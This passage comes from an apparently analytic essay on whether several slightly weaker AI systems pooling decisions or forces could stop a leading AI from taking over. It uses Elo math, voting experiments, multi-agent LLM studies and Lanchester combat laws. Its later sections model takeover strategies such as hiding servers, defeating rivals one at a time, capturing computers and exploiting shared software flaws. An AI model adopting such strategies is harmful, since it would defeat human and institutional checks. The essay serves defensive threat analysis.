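If the side with the best idea wins, and a group always recognizes its own best idea, then the group's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, as in the toy model where the highest random number wins. In the running example, the leader has a strength of 1 and the five rivals have a combined strength of 4.5, so the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 4.5), or about 18%.

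The leader is level with N equal rivals when it is N times as strong as each of them. On the Elo scale, that is a lead of

400 × log10(N) points over each rival.

| Number of rivals | Lead over each that gives an even match (points) | Leader's chance with an 18-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 53% |
| 2 | 120 | 36% |
| 5 | 280 | 18% |
| 10 | 400 | 10% |
| 100 | 800 | 1% |

The leader would need an advantage of about 660 points, more than ten times Stockfish's margin over Reckless, to win nine times out of ten against five rivals that pool their decisions perfectly.

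If the rivals pool a resource such as computing power, the leader needs five times each rival's resources for an even match, whatever the decisiveness exponent. That ratio corresponds to a lead of 154 rating points at the exponent for Connect Four and 350 at the higher exponent for Hex. A higher exponent therefore favors the coalition, as before, unless pooling is so inefficient that the coalition has fewer usable resources than the leader.

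Even inefficient pooling can overcome an 18-point lead, though. If the coalition performs with the strength of k rivals, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.9k), which is one half when k is 1.11. The five rivals therefore have an even chance if together they are only 11% stronger than one of them alone. Against a leader 200 points ahead of each of them, k would have to be about 3.2.

### Voting and shared mistakes

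Voting is the simplest way to pool decisions. The classic argument for it is the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Multi-agent Team Formation* (Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe, 2013) states it for a choice between two options. If the members vote independently and their average chance of being right is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than the members are alone. For example, if five voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time.

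Suppose the leader gets 70% of such decisions right and each of the five rivals gets 63%, which is 90% as many. If the rivals' errors are independent, their majority is right 73% of the time and beats the leader. But on harder decisions, where the leader is right 60% of the time and each rival 54%, the majority is right only 57% of the time and loses. The majority and the leader are equally accurate when the leader is right about 64% of the time.

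The weakest assumption is that the rivals decide independently. If all five are right or wrong together on a third of the decisions, their majority's accuracy drops from 73% to 70%, which eliminates its advantage over the leader. Rival AI systems learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they probably share many mistakes.

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) surveys studies in which groups of people usually did better than individuals at puzzles, mazes and estimates. In one from 1932, groups of four solved far more logic problems than people working alone, and members rejected each other's wrong suggestions more often than their own. In another, from 1952, groups of four were no better than pairs at a game like twenty questions. But these groups were competing with individuals of similar average ability, while a coalition of weaker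 players has to beat a player better than any of its members.

### Teams of Go programs

In a closer test, Marcolino and colleagues had teams of four or six Go programs vote on every move in games against Fuego, the strongest program in the experiment, on a small 9 × 9 board. The four-program team consisted of GnuGo, Pachi, MoGo and Fuego. The larger team added two weaker variants of Fuego.

Over 1,000 games, the mixed team of six did significantly better against Fuego than a single copy of Fuego did. It also did about 7% better than a team of Fuego copies, which don't always choose the same move because their search is partly random. But without a database of opening moves, the difference between the mixed team and the copies was not statistically significant. The mixed team also included Fuego, whereas the rivals in the running example don't include the leader.

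Suppose a mixed team of five programs faces four kinds of position. Two of the programs find the best move in three kinds, and the other three find it in only two. If their weaknesses differ, a majority can be right in all four kinds, while any number of copies of the best program will all fail in the same one. Marcolino and colleagues prove that a mixed team can beat copies of the strongest program only if some other program is better than it in at least one kind of position. To check this, they gave Fuego 50 times its usual thinking time and used its choices to estimate the best moves in 100 positions. Each of the weaker programs chose these moves more often than the normal Fuego in 17 to 26 of the positions, though the difference was statistically significant in only 6 to 12.

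*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, 2014) explains why copies fail by separating two sources of error. A program has a biased view of which moves are good, and its search adds random noise. Copies share the bias, so voting cancels only the noise. Under mild assumptions, a team of copies keeps making mistakes in some fixed share of positions however large it gets, while a team of programs with different biases approaches perfect play as it grows.

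They tested this with up to 25 variants of Fuego, made by randomly changing its settings. The original Fuego was stronger than any variant, so this test is closer to the running example. Two variants voting together won about 35% of games against the original. Twenty-five different variants won 57%, compared with 45.9% for 25 copies of one randomly chosen variant.

That is a real victory for many weaker players, but it is far from perfect pooling. Going from two variants to 25 multiplied the team's strength by about 2.5, when perfect pooling would have multiplied it by 12.5. On the straight line that Jiang and colleagues fitted to the results, going from one variant to five is worth only about 27 rating points. This would just be enough to overcome the leader's 18-point lead. If the leader replied by letting five copies of itself vote, it would gain about 15 points and be slightly ahead again.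 (Differences this small are well within the noise of the experiment.)

The mixed team's results stayed well below 100% for two likely reasons. A single bad move can lose an otherwise excellent game, and variants of one program probably share some blind spots. Five AI systems from different companies may differ from one another more than the 25 versions of Fuego did. If the leading system runs thousands of copies of itself, the copies will tend to agree even when they are wrong.

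### Champions against the World

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the top-rated chess player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose each of their moves by vote. If strengths added up, 50,000 players rated 1,000 would have a combined rating of about 2,880, slightly above Kasparov's at the time.

Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into any other game. The crowd played so well largely because of how it organized itself. Four teenage experts recommended moves, and players analyzed them in an online forum. One of the experts, the 15-year-old American women's champion Irina Krush, kept a shared record of every suggestion and the best known replies to it. Grandmasters began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including a new idea on move 10 that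 gave the World a good position.

The World lost because its voters chose the wrong proposal on move 54, when it could still have drawn. Three of the four experts recommended moves that would have held the draw, but the voters followed Krush, whose suggestion that time lost the game. Kasparov had also been reading the forum throughout, so the World gave away its plans by discussing them in public.

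A crowd did better in 2025, when more than 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen in 32 moves. LatestLY reported that Chess.com, which hosted the game, had expected Carlsen to win easily. The game used a variant of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row, so neither side could rely on memorized openings. Five coaches advised the crowd. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that on move five, 35% of the votes went to a move that would have lost a piece, only 700 votes too few for it to be played. Later, the players began to look ahead for tempting mistakes and warn one another about them. One coach said they kept asking how Carlsen would win if they didn't collapse. That was a good question for a side that only needed a draw, and it would be a good one for a coalition trying to prevent a takeover.

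Such results are unusual. Anatoly Karpov easily beat an online crowd in 1996. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Carlsen drew a similar game at age 11 and beat a team of Norwegians in 2014, and that Viswanathan Anand checkmated a crowd of around 70,000 in 2024. The crowds drew two of these six games and lost four, which is far better than a typical member could hope for.

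The schedule also helped the weaker players. In 1999, the World had a day and a half for each move, to allow for recommendations, discussion, voting and counting. Carlsen's opponents had 24 hours. A group that needs this long to agree would be in trouble if its opponent could act before the vote was over. AI systems can confer much faster than people, but a leading system that doesn't have to confer would still save that time.

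### Many attempts by a weaker model

An AI system can also combine its own attempts, by trying a task several times and submitting the best result. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, tested this with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. One attempt per task solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts per task, at least one was correct for 79.0% of the tasks.

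The system then had to pick a repair without seeing the hidden tests that decide whether it works. AI reviewers first rejected repairs that looked wrong, then compared the rest in pairs, and the system submitted the one that won the most comparisons. This raised the success rate to 76.4%, the same as the reported score of Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.5, though the two scores come from different set-ups. Both cost around a dollar per task.

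The attempts also tended to fail on the same tasks. If every attempt had an independent 67% chance on every task, all eight would be expected to fail on fewer than one task in the whole set, but they all failed on 105. Doubling the number of attempts to 16 raised the share of tasks with at least one correct repair only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues point out that if a model has no chance of solving a task, more attempts by the same model can't help, however good the selection is. A coalition of different models would presumably face fewer tasks it had no chance of solving than a single model making many attempts.

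If each comparison favors the better answer even slightly more often than not, and the comparisons' errors are independent, a majority vote over enough of them will almost always be right. In practice, going beyond three votes per pair added little. Giving the judges better information helped more than adding votes. For another model, Qwen3.6-27B, letting the judges read the surrounding code raised the success rate from 67.0% to 69.6% with the same set of proposed repairs.

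### Answers that a computer can check

Pooling becomes much easier when a program can test each answer, because the group then needs only one correct answer and doesn't have to agree on which one it is. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the checker is perfect, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A system that succeeds one time in ten would reach 90% with 22 attempts. With seven it would reach 52%, about the same as one attempt by a system five times as successful.

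Real checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose a checker accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the chance of success, when the system submits the first answer that passes, as

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here a = τp is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted. As N grows, success approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. For the system that succeeds one time in ten, if the checker accepts every correct answer, this limit is 69% when it also accepts 5% of wrong answers and 92% when it accepts 1% of them. The limit matters most for weak systems on hard tasks, because they produce many more wrong answers that the checker could accept.

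A coalition can test in advance whether having some members check others' answers will work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) studied 144 pairings between AI models that solved problems and models that checked the answers. It found that a single round of checking predicted fairly well how much a solver would gain from up to ten attempts.

The leader can make repeated attempts too. Suppose it solves half of the problems in some class per attempt and each rival solves 45%. With a perfect checker and independent errors, five rivals with one attempt each find a solution 95% of the time, compared with 50% for a single attempt by the leader. But if the leader also makes five attempts, it succeeds 97% of the time. The coalition's advantage therefore comes mostly from making more attempts. A leader with enough computing power could cancel that advantage by running copies of itself, although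 the copies would all have the same blind spots.

Some of the most important contests have good ways to test a proposal before using it. An attacker can test a hack on a copy of the software, and a defender can test whether a repair stops it. Nobody can test a political strategy or a war plan this way, so a coalition has to rely on judgment to choose between the ones its members propose.

### When AI systems confer

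Without a checker, the obvious approach is to let the systems discuss the question and then vote. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of four AI models of different abilities, including several of the strongest of 2025. The teams discussed each question for four rounds before voting. The table compares them with their best member on 100 questions from each of five sets.

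| Test | Best single model | Majority vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | At least one model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 83% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 73% | 76% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 44% | 51% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 14% | 28% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 61% | 63% | 79.0% |

The last column shows the score each team could have reached by choosing a correct member's answer whenever there was one. The teams actually scored slightly below their best member on four of the tests and 10.5 points below on the fifth. Simple voting failed worst on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest test, where it scored half as much as the best single model. Most of the members were usually wrong on that test, and the jury theorem is no reason to trust a majority of voters who are usually wrong.

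Teams had more trouble deferring to the expert than identifying it. In one exercise, teams of models ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. One member had NASA's answers and the reasoning behind them, and the others knew that it was the expert. The teams' rankings still contained 82% more error than the expert's own. In the transcripts, the other members kept proposing compromises between the expert's ranking and theirs, and teams that did this more got worse results. Results also worsened as teams grew from two members to four to eight. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, so this may be a habit of current models that better training could remove. The exercise also used small, older models.

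Pappu and colleagues chose members of unequal ability, whereas the rivals in the running example are equals. A coalition can also skip deliberation and follow its best member. It would then be 18 points behind the leader and win 47% of the time, so bad pooling does the coalition no harm if the members know to avoid it. But they may not agree on which of them is best.

Discussion can also reduce the variety that makes pooling worthwhile. In a transcript in *The Interaction Tax* (2026), an agent saw another model's approach to a problem, dropped its own, and switched to a standard method. The score went up that time, but the team had one fewer idea to choose from. In another transcript, a model combining three proposals correctly picked the one with the best score, gave a mathematically wrong reason for it, and discarded the others.

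It seems better for a team's members to work separately and have a good judge choose the best answer. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) compared teams of different models with teams of copies on 42 tasks. Under majority voting, the mixed team did no better than the copies, winning 49.6% of comparisons. It did better only when a judge selected the best answer. Selecting an answer also worked far better than merging the answers into one. Three copies of the same model gave answers so similar that three independent judges called all 756 comparisons between them ties.

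### Dividing the work

Five weaker systems may gain more by splitting up a job than by voting on it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) concludes that AI teams tend to do well when a task divides into separate parts, but can do worse than a single agent when each step depends on the last. In such step-by-step tasks, team members spend time communicating, interfere with one another's work and wait for the slowest member.

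In the earlier example about preparing a defense, the leader needed nine days, each rival needed ten, and five rivals could do it in two if they divided the work perfectly. If one system has to do 30% of the work in sequence, the rivals need 4.4 days. Ignoring communication time, they would still finish before the leader as long as less than 87.5% of the work was sequential. This again treats each system as one worker, but a leader with enough computers could divide the same work among its copies.

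Dividing the work also makes the team depend on each of its members. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a software company of five AI agents: a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. They then replaced individual members with a much weaker model. With a weak engineer, the project failed completely, even though the team still produced large amounts of code and looked efficient by the usual measures. A weak member in any other role only reduced how much of the project the team completed.

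With several weak members, the losses compounded. If each of five rivals did its part 90% as well as the leader would have, the coalition's result would be 0.9^5, or 59%, of the leader's. Under perfect pooling, by contrast, each additional member adds strength. The experiment used fairly old models and a single small project, so the exact rule may not hold elsewhere, but many real operations do depend on every member doing its part well. For example, a plan to shut down a leader's hidden copies could fail because one rival did its share badly.

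Spare members are useful in such cases because the coalition doesn't have to give everyone a job. *On the Power of Dominated Players in Team Competitions* (Jin, Tang and Chen, 2016) proves that a team with more players than it needs can leave out its weakest ones without hurting its chances if the players' strengths are transitive. If strengths aren't transitive, even a player who loses to everyone on the other team can sometimes help by making the team's choices harder to predict. A coalition can also give the most important job to whichever member is best at it. If that member is better at the job than the leader, the leader can't match that advantage by making more copies of itself.

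## How many weaker fighters equal one better one?

A coalition that makes worse decisions than the leader could still win by attrition. If the two sides destroy each other's computers, robots or soldiers, the larger side can lose more of them and keep fighting. How far quality makes up for numbers then depends on whether the larger side can use all its fighters at once.

Most models of combat start from two laws that the English engineer Lanchester published in 1914. *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916) contrasts ancient battles, in which soldiers with swords fight one-on-one, with modern ones, in which everyone can shoot at anyone. A general with twice as many swordsmen can't get twice as many into the fight, because the extra men have to wait behind the front line, whereas extra riflemen can fire from the start.

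### Deriving the two laws

Let L be the number of fighters on the leader's side and R the number on the other side. The *quality multiplier* Q is the number of enemy fighters that one of the leader's fighters destroys in the time an enemy fighter destroys one of the leader's.

In a battle of duels, losses depend on how many duels are going on, which is the same number D for both sides:

dL/dt = −D and dR/dt = −QD.

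Dividing the second equation by the first gives dR/dL = Q, so the enemy loses Q fighters for each one the leader loses. The quantity QL − R therefore stays constant. If it is positive at the start, R reaches zero first and the leader wins. Under this *linear law*, a side's fighting strength is its quality times its numbers.

Artillery firing blindly into an area follows the same law. More enemies in the area mean more hits per shell, so each side's losses are proportional to the product LR, which cancels when one side's losses are divided by the other's.

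When everyone can aim at everyone, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. If we measure time so that one enemy fighter destroys one opponent per unit,

dL/dt = −R and dR/dt = −QL.

Dividing one rate by the other gives dR/dL = QL/R, or R dR = QL dL. Integrating shows that QL² − R² stays constant. This is the *square law*, under which fighting strength is quality times the square of numbers. In an example from *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005), an army whose units are three times as effective as the enemy's still loses if the enemy has twice as many units, because 2² is more than 3.

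Numbers count twice because a larger army fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets. Lanchester gives the example of a machine gunner who can do as much damage as 16 riflemen but can replace only four of them in an open battle. The enemy fires at the gunner alone instead of spreading its fire over four people, so the gunner lasts a quarter as long as each rifleman would.

In the running example, each rival has 90% of the leader's strength, so Q is 1/0.9, or 1.11. In a battle of duels, the leader's fighters therefore win 53% of the time, the same as with the 18-point rating gap. Q also depends on how hard a fighter is to destroy. If the leader's fighters were 11% better at attacking and 11% harder to destroy, Q would be 1.11², or 1.23.

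### The leader against five equal forces

Suppose that the leader and each of its five rivals have a force of size 1. Each force could be a million copies of an AI system. (MacKay shows that grouping fighters into larger units doesn't change the winner.)

If the leader fights all five rivals together under the square law, its strength is Q × 1² and theirs is 5², so it needs a Q above 25 to win. This is because it faces five times as much fire as it would from one rival and has five times as many enemies to destroy.

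If the leader can fight its rivals one at a time, each rival has a strength of 1² = 1. Each victory takes 1 off the leader's strength, from Q to Q − 1, then Q − 2, and so on. The leader needs a Q above 5 to have anything left after five fights. If it can rebuild its whole force before each fight, it only has to be stronger than one rival each time, so any Q above 1 is enough.

| How the leader fights the five rivals | Q needed, square law | Q needed, linear law | Result at Q = 1.11 |
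|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 25 | 5 | Leader loses |
| One at a time, without recovering | 5 | 5 | Leader loses |
| One at a time, with full recovery | 1 | 1 | Leader wins |

A leader with a multiplier of 1.11 is far below the first two thresholds. Under the square law, it would beat the first rival with 32% of its force left, and the second rival would then destroy it and keep 94% of its force. But if the leader could recover to 95% of its original size before each fight, it would beat all five. Recovering almost completely between fights would help it more than being four times as good as its rivals, because a leader with a multiplier of 4 and no recovery would have nothing left after the fourth fight.

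The leader doesn't gain by splitting its force equally to attack all five at once. Its strength in each battle would be Q × (1/5)² against 1, so it would again need Q to be above 25.

More computing power would help the leader more than slightly better fighters. With Q at 1.11, the leader could beat the united coalition under the square law if it had 4.7 times as many fighters as each rival. If it fought them one at a time, it would need only 2.1 times as many, or about 30% of all the forces in the conflict, even without recovering between fights. A leader could plausibly have this much computing power while being only slightly ahead in ability.

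All these thresholds are based on the assumption that the stronger side always wins. When two sides are as close as 1.11 to 1, luck could decide any of the five fights, so the threshold of 1 understates the lead the leader needs.

### Defeat in detail at Trafalgar

*Defeat in detail* means beating the parts of a larger force one at a time, before they can combine. In Lanchester's example, two equally good armies have 1,000 men each. If one catches the other split into two halves, it destroys the first 500 and has 866 men left, then destroys the other 500 and has 707 left.

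The main historical example is Admiral Nelson's plan from October 1805, shortly before the Battle of Trafalgar. Nelson expected to have 40 British ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. Fleets had traditionally fought in parallel lines, ship against ship. By the square law, such a battle would have destroyed every British ship and left about 23 enemy ships, since √(46² − 40²) ≈ 23.

Nelson planned to cut the enemy's line in the middle instead. Thirty-two British ships would attack the 23 at the rear, while the other eight delayed the 23 at the front. Sailing ships could take hours to turn around and come back, so the front half would be slow to help. Lanchester's law gives the following results:

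- The 32 ships destroy the rear half and have about 22 left (32² − 23² = 495).
- The eight ships are lost, but they reduce the front half from 23 ships to about 21.6 (23² − 8² = 465).
- The remaining 22 then beat the remaining 21.6, and between five and six British ships survive (495 − 465 = 30).

Splitting the enemy lets a smaller fleet with ships of the same quality win narrowly instead of being annihilated. An even split was the best choice because it minimizes the sum of the squares of the two parts' sizes. Lanchester was struck by how well Nelson's plan fits the theory but allowed that Nelson could have reached it through experience.

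On the day, 27 British ships attacked 33 in two columns instead of three, and the wind was so light that the front of the enemy's line couldn't get back in time. The British won, but they were also better sailors and gunners. Under the square law, 27 ships would beat 33 in a straight fight if each were 1.5 times as good, so we can't tell from this battle alone how much of the victory came from dividing the enemy.

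A coalition is much weaker if the leader can choose when to meet each member. A fleet split into two equal parts needs 41% more ships to match its united strength, and one split into five needs 2.24 times as many. Lanchester also considered the extreme case of a very large number of tiny forces, which have almost no fighting value however large their total. If the coalition's five units of force were spread over a thousand groups, and the leader met them one at a time, their combined strength would be 25/1,000, or 0.025. The leader would beat them all and lose about 1% of its force.

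This matters for the idea that giving everyone a powerful AI would keep the strongest one in check. If the strongest AI could attack the owners of the others separately and in the open, their large total number would give them little protection. Lanchester made an exception for small forces that hide or dig in, because the larger side can't use its weapons effectively against them.

Lanchester also warned that an enemy that had beaten half of a divided fleet might go home for repairs and return at full strength. The half that fights first also knows it is expected to lose, which hurts morale. A rival that the leader is likely to attack first might therefore prefer to make a deal.

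### How well the laws fit real battles

The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) points out that far more work has gone into the theory than into checking it. The theory's best-known success is its match with the Battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, when American troops took a heavily fortified island from about 21,500 Japanese defenders. In 1954, J. H. Engel judged by eye that the square law fit the records of the battle well.

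*Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated Engel's work with a computer and compared several laws. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) did the same for the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union. The table gives the fit as R², which is 1 if a model reproduces the data perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average every day. Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend only on its own size, as they might in an epidemic.

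| Data | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American troops in action each day | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Kursk, losses each day, fighting units only | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Kursk, losses each day, all combat units | 0.16 or less | 0.16 | 0.16 or less |

For all combat units at Kursk, the exact figures are 0.10 for the square law and 0.08 for the logarithmic law.

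Iwo Jima is the easier test of the two battles. No daily records of Japanese losses exist, so a model only has to match the American numbers and bring the Japanese ones down to about zero by the end. Stymfal also fitted the number of troops present, which includes 19,000 reinforcements whose arrival dates every model takes as given. Many other combinations of exponents fit almost as well as the square law. Dinges had records from both sides and tried to reproduce daily losses, which vary much more than troop numbers.

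Most other tests have found little support for either law. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the basic laws fit especially well or consistently fit better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) rejected both the linear and the square law for the German offensive of 1944–45. Horwood, MacKay and Price studied several air campaigns and found that the square law doesn't apply to them, although Lanchester expected it to suit air combat particularly well. They also found that attack and defense follow different patterns. The Dupuy Institute found that the link between the ratio of forces and the ratio of losses didn't change significantly from battles of 1600–1900 to those of 1904–1991. It should have changed if modern weapons had replaced one law with the other.

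MacKay didn't expect the square law to fit well, because it describes constant, indiscriminate slaughter, during which nobody keeps careful records. Good records are more likely to come from a series of small engagements, in which the larger army may not have outnumbered its opponent at any given spot.

The doubts about the square law make surprisingly little difference to the running example. A more general version makes strength equal to quality times numbers raised to some exponent, which is 1 for the linear law and 2 for the square law. MacKay cites an analysis of a range of battles that implies an exponent of 0.7. At that value, the leader needs Q to be above 5^0.7, or about 3.1, to beat five rivals together. Fighting them one at a time without recovery takes a Q above 5 whatever the exponent, because each rival's force has size 1, and 1 to any power is 1. A multiplier of 1.11 falls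 well short in every case. (With an exponent below 1, the rivals would actually do better to fight in turn.)

### Ants, knights and obstacles

Since the laws favor different sides, each side has a reason to seek the conditions that suit it. Lanchester imagines 100 machine gunners facing 1,200 riflemen, with each gunner again worth 16 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire blindly, the gunners win because their strength is 16 × 100 = 1,600 against 1,200. If the riflemen advance until they can aim, they win even if they lose half their men on the way, because their strength is then 600² = 360,000 against 16 × 100² = 160,000.

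Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested the effect of terrain in controlled experiments, first in the video game *Age of Empires II*. According to their summary, *Ant warfare*, a small army of strong Teutonic Knights could defeat up to 50 weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen on an open map. Where water divided the map into narrow passages, nine Knights could defeat up to 70, because the Swordsmen could no longer surround them.

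Researchers put 20 Australian meat ants in a plastic container with up to 200 Argentine ants. Meat ants are much larger and always win one-on-one. Some containers had a bare floor, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to it. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips. This may help explain why invasive Argentine ants do well where people have cleared away the undergrowth and debris.

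The ant experiment shows the direction of the effect better than its size, because its main result is the number of meat ants killed, not the number of Argentine ants needed to match one. The game gives a rough idea of the size. If nine Knights broke even with 50 Swordsmen under a pure square law, each Knight would have a quality multiplier of (50/9)², or about 31. Under a pure linear law, nine such Knights would match nearly 280 Swordsmen, four times as many as they beat among the obstacles. The obstacles therefore moved the fight only part of the way from the square law to the linear law.

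### Which law would AI systems follow?

A conflict between AI systems would roughly follow the square law if each side could find the other's data centers and attack them with all its copies at once, by hacking or with drones. Each successful attack would also have to reduce the computing power available for hitting back. Five rivals would then be very hard to beat. Even a weak ally would help, because it would draw some of the leader's attacks. In MacKay's model of mixed forces, a side's strength is its average quality times the square of its numbers. Four rivals of quality 1 have a strength of 4² = 16. Adding a fifth that can't attack lowers the average quality to 0.8 but raises the strength to 0.8 × 5² = 20.

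Bottlenecks would push the conflict toward the linear law. If the only way into the leader's network is a well-guarded connection, a million copies trying to break in may mostly repeat one another's attempts. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) includes equations that behave like the square law for small groups and like the linear law for large ones, where the fighting turns into a series of duels. The leader's quality would count for more under the linear law, but it would still need to be five times as good as each rival to beat all of them.

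Hiding could help the leader far more than a small advantage in quality. In the *ambush model*, which *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) credits to Deitchman, one side can aim while the other has to fire blindly. Suppose the leader runs on servers that its rivals can't locate, while it knows exactly where they are. Let c be the rate at which the rivals' blind attacks succeed against the leader's full force, as a share of the rate for aimed attacks. Then

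dL/dt = −cRL and dR/dt = −QL.

Dividing and integrating as before shows that the leader wins if 2QL/c is greater than R². With L = 1, R = 5 and Q = 1.11, the leader beats all five rivals together if c is below about 9%. So a leader only slightly better than its rivals could defeat them all if hiding made their attacks a little over 11 times less effective.

A large force is hard to hide. Big data centers use a lot of electricity and are easy to find, so a hidden leader might have to manage with much less computing power. With a tenth as much, it would need c to be below 0.9%. It would also have to attack without revealing its location. The coalition's best response, like that of Lanchester's riflemen, is to accept heavy losses to bring the leader into view. Governments could do some of this searching in advance by tracking the location of all large computers.

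### Conflicts without attrition

Both laws assume that the sides wear each other down gradually, but some of the most worrying attacks wouldn't work that way. A pathogen released without warning, as in Bengio's example, could do most of its damage before anyone hit back. If all five rivals used software with the same flaw, the leader could disable them together, and five rivals would then offer no more protection than one. The coalition would be better protected if its members used different software, or if one of them found the flaw first and shared the fix.

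Copying also changes what counts as a loss. Deleting one copy of an AI system achieves little if its owner can start another on the same computer a minute later. A side gets weaker when it loses the computers themselves, and an attacker that captures them can add them to its own force. A leader that captures computers instead of destroying them might therefore have a larger force after its first victory than before it. It would then be in the last row of the table of thresholds, where a multiplier of 1.11 is enough.

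Politics and persuasion may involve nothing like attrition. A rival that loses an argument in front of a government committee still has all its computers the next day and can try again. Lanchester accepted a similar limit in ordinary war, where morale and training affect the result but no equation can account for them. The quality multiplier has to represent all such differences, and the equations give no way to calculate it before the fighting starts.

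## What do outnumbered armies' victories show about quality against numbers?

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general and theorist who fought against Napoleon, thought even the most talented general in Europe would find it very hard to beat an enemy with twice as many soldiers. He could name only two such victories, both won by Frederick the Great in 1757. By Clausewitz's figures, Frederick beat 50,000 men with 25,000 at Rossbach, and 80,000 with 30,000 at Leuthen. Napoleon had 160,000 men against 280,000 at Leipzig and lost.

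Clausewitz meant this estimate to apply only to the Europe of his own time, where armies had much the same weapons, organization and training. He wouldn't count Sweden's victory over a far larger Russian army at Narva in 1700, because he didn't consider the Russians comparable opponents then. This restriction makes the estimate more relevant to the running example, where rivals with 90% of the leader's strength are also comparable opponents.

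Frederick won at Leuthen by marching most of his army out of sight behind some low hills and attacking one end of the Austrian line before the rest could turn to meet him. Winning through quality alone would have taken a multiplier of at least 2.7 under Lanchester's linear law or 7.1 under the square law, and his soldiers weren't seven times as good as the Austrians. The leading AI system's multiplier of 1.11 makes up for an enemy with 11% more fighters under the linear law or 5% more under the square law, but the coalition against it has 400% more.

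### Dupuy's multipliers

Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel who became a military historian, tried to measure quality separately from everything else. Dupuy (1997), in *Technology And The Human Factor In War*, divides the ratio of the two sides' actual performance by the ratio that their numbers, weapons and circumstances would lead one to expect:

multiplier = actual power ratio / expected power ratio.

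For example, at Antietam in 1862, during the American Civil War, General McClellan attacked with 89,000 Union soldiers against Robert E. Lee's 39,000 Confederates. Dupuy's model, which allows for the advantage of defending, gives the Confederates 0.71 times the Union's power. They held their ground, and Dupuy scores their performance at 1.16 times the Union's, based on whether each side achieved its mission, the ground it gained or held, and its casualties. The Confederates' multiplier is therefore 1.16/0.71, or 1.63. Dupuy assumes the soldiers on both sides were equally good, so he credits the whole multiplier to Lee.

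The multiplier depends a good deal on how one scores Antietam. Many historians consider the battle a Union success because Lee soon retreated and gave up the invasion. Scoring it as a draw would lower the multiplier to 1.41.

The table shows Dupuy's estimates for some other armies. A multiplier of 2.4 means that 100 German soldiers were worth 240 Soviet soldiers with similar equipment. Under the square law, each German soldier would need to be 2.4², or about 5.8, times as effective as a Soviet soldier for 100 to match 240, so the last column gives the square of each multiplier.

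| Forces compared | Dupuy's multiplier | Square-law equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Germans against the Western Allies, 1943–45 | About 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Israelis against Egyptians, 1967 | 1.75 | 3.1 |
| Israelis against Egyptians, 1973 | 1.98 | 3.9 |
| A German tank corps against Soviets at Kursk, 1943 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| British against Argentines in the Falklands, 1982 | 2.5 to 4 (rough estimate) | 6 to 16 |

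Dupuy's casualty figures are fairly close to the last column. At Kursk, every 100 Germans in the tank corps inflicted 5.15 casualties a day, and every 100 Soviets inflicted 1.11, a ratio of 4.6. Against the Western Allies, the ratio averaged about 1.5 in the Germans' favor.

Germany still lost to both sets of opponents, and Dupuy attributes its defeat to their greater numbers. Germany's multiplier of 1.2 against the Western Allies was already larger than the leading AI system's 1.11.

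### Does the multiplier measure quality?

One objection is that the multiplier is whatever the model leaves unexplained. If Dupuy overestimates the value of a hill, or one side gets lucky, the error gets counted as "quality". He also wrote, in a passage the Dupuy Institute reprints, that whenever an outnumbered force won, its combat power was greater than the loser's. Nothing could disprove this if we infer combat power from who won.

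The Dupuy Institute ran into this problem when it tested a version of Dupuy's model on First World War battles. The model predicted that the German defenders would hold Hill 142 in 1918, but the attacking American marines won. Giving the marines a multiplier of 1.5 corrected the prediction. That is reasonable if other battles show that the marines were unusually good, as the institute says they do, but it explains nothing if the only evidence for the multiplier is the marines' victory at Hill 142.

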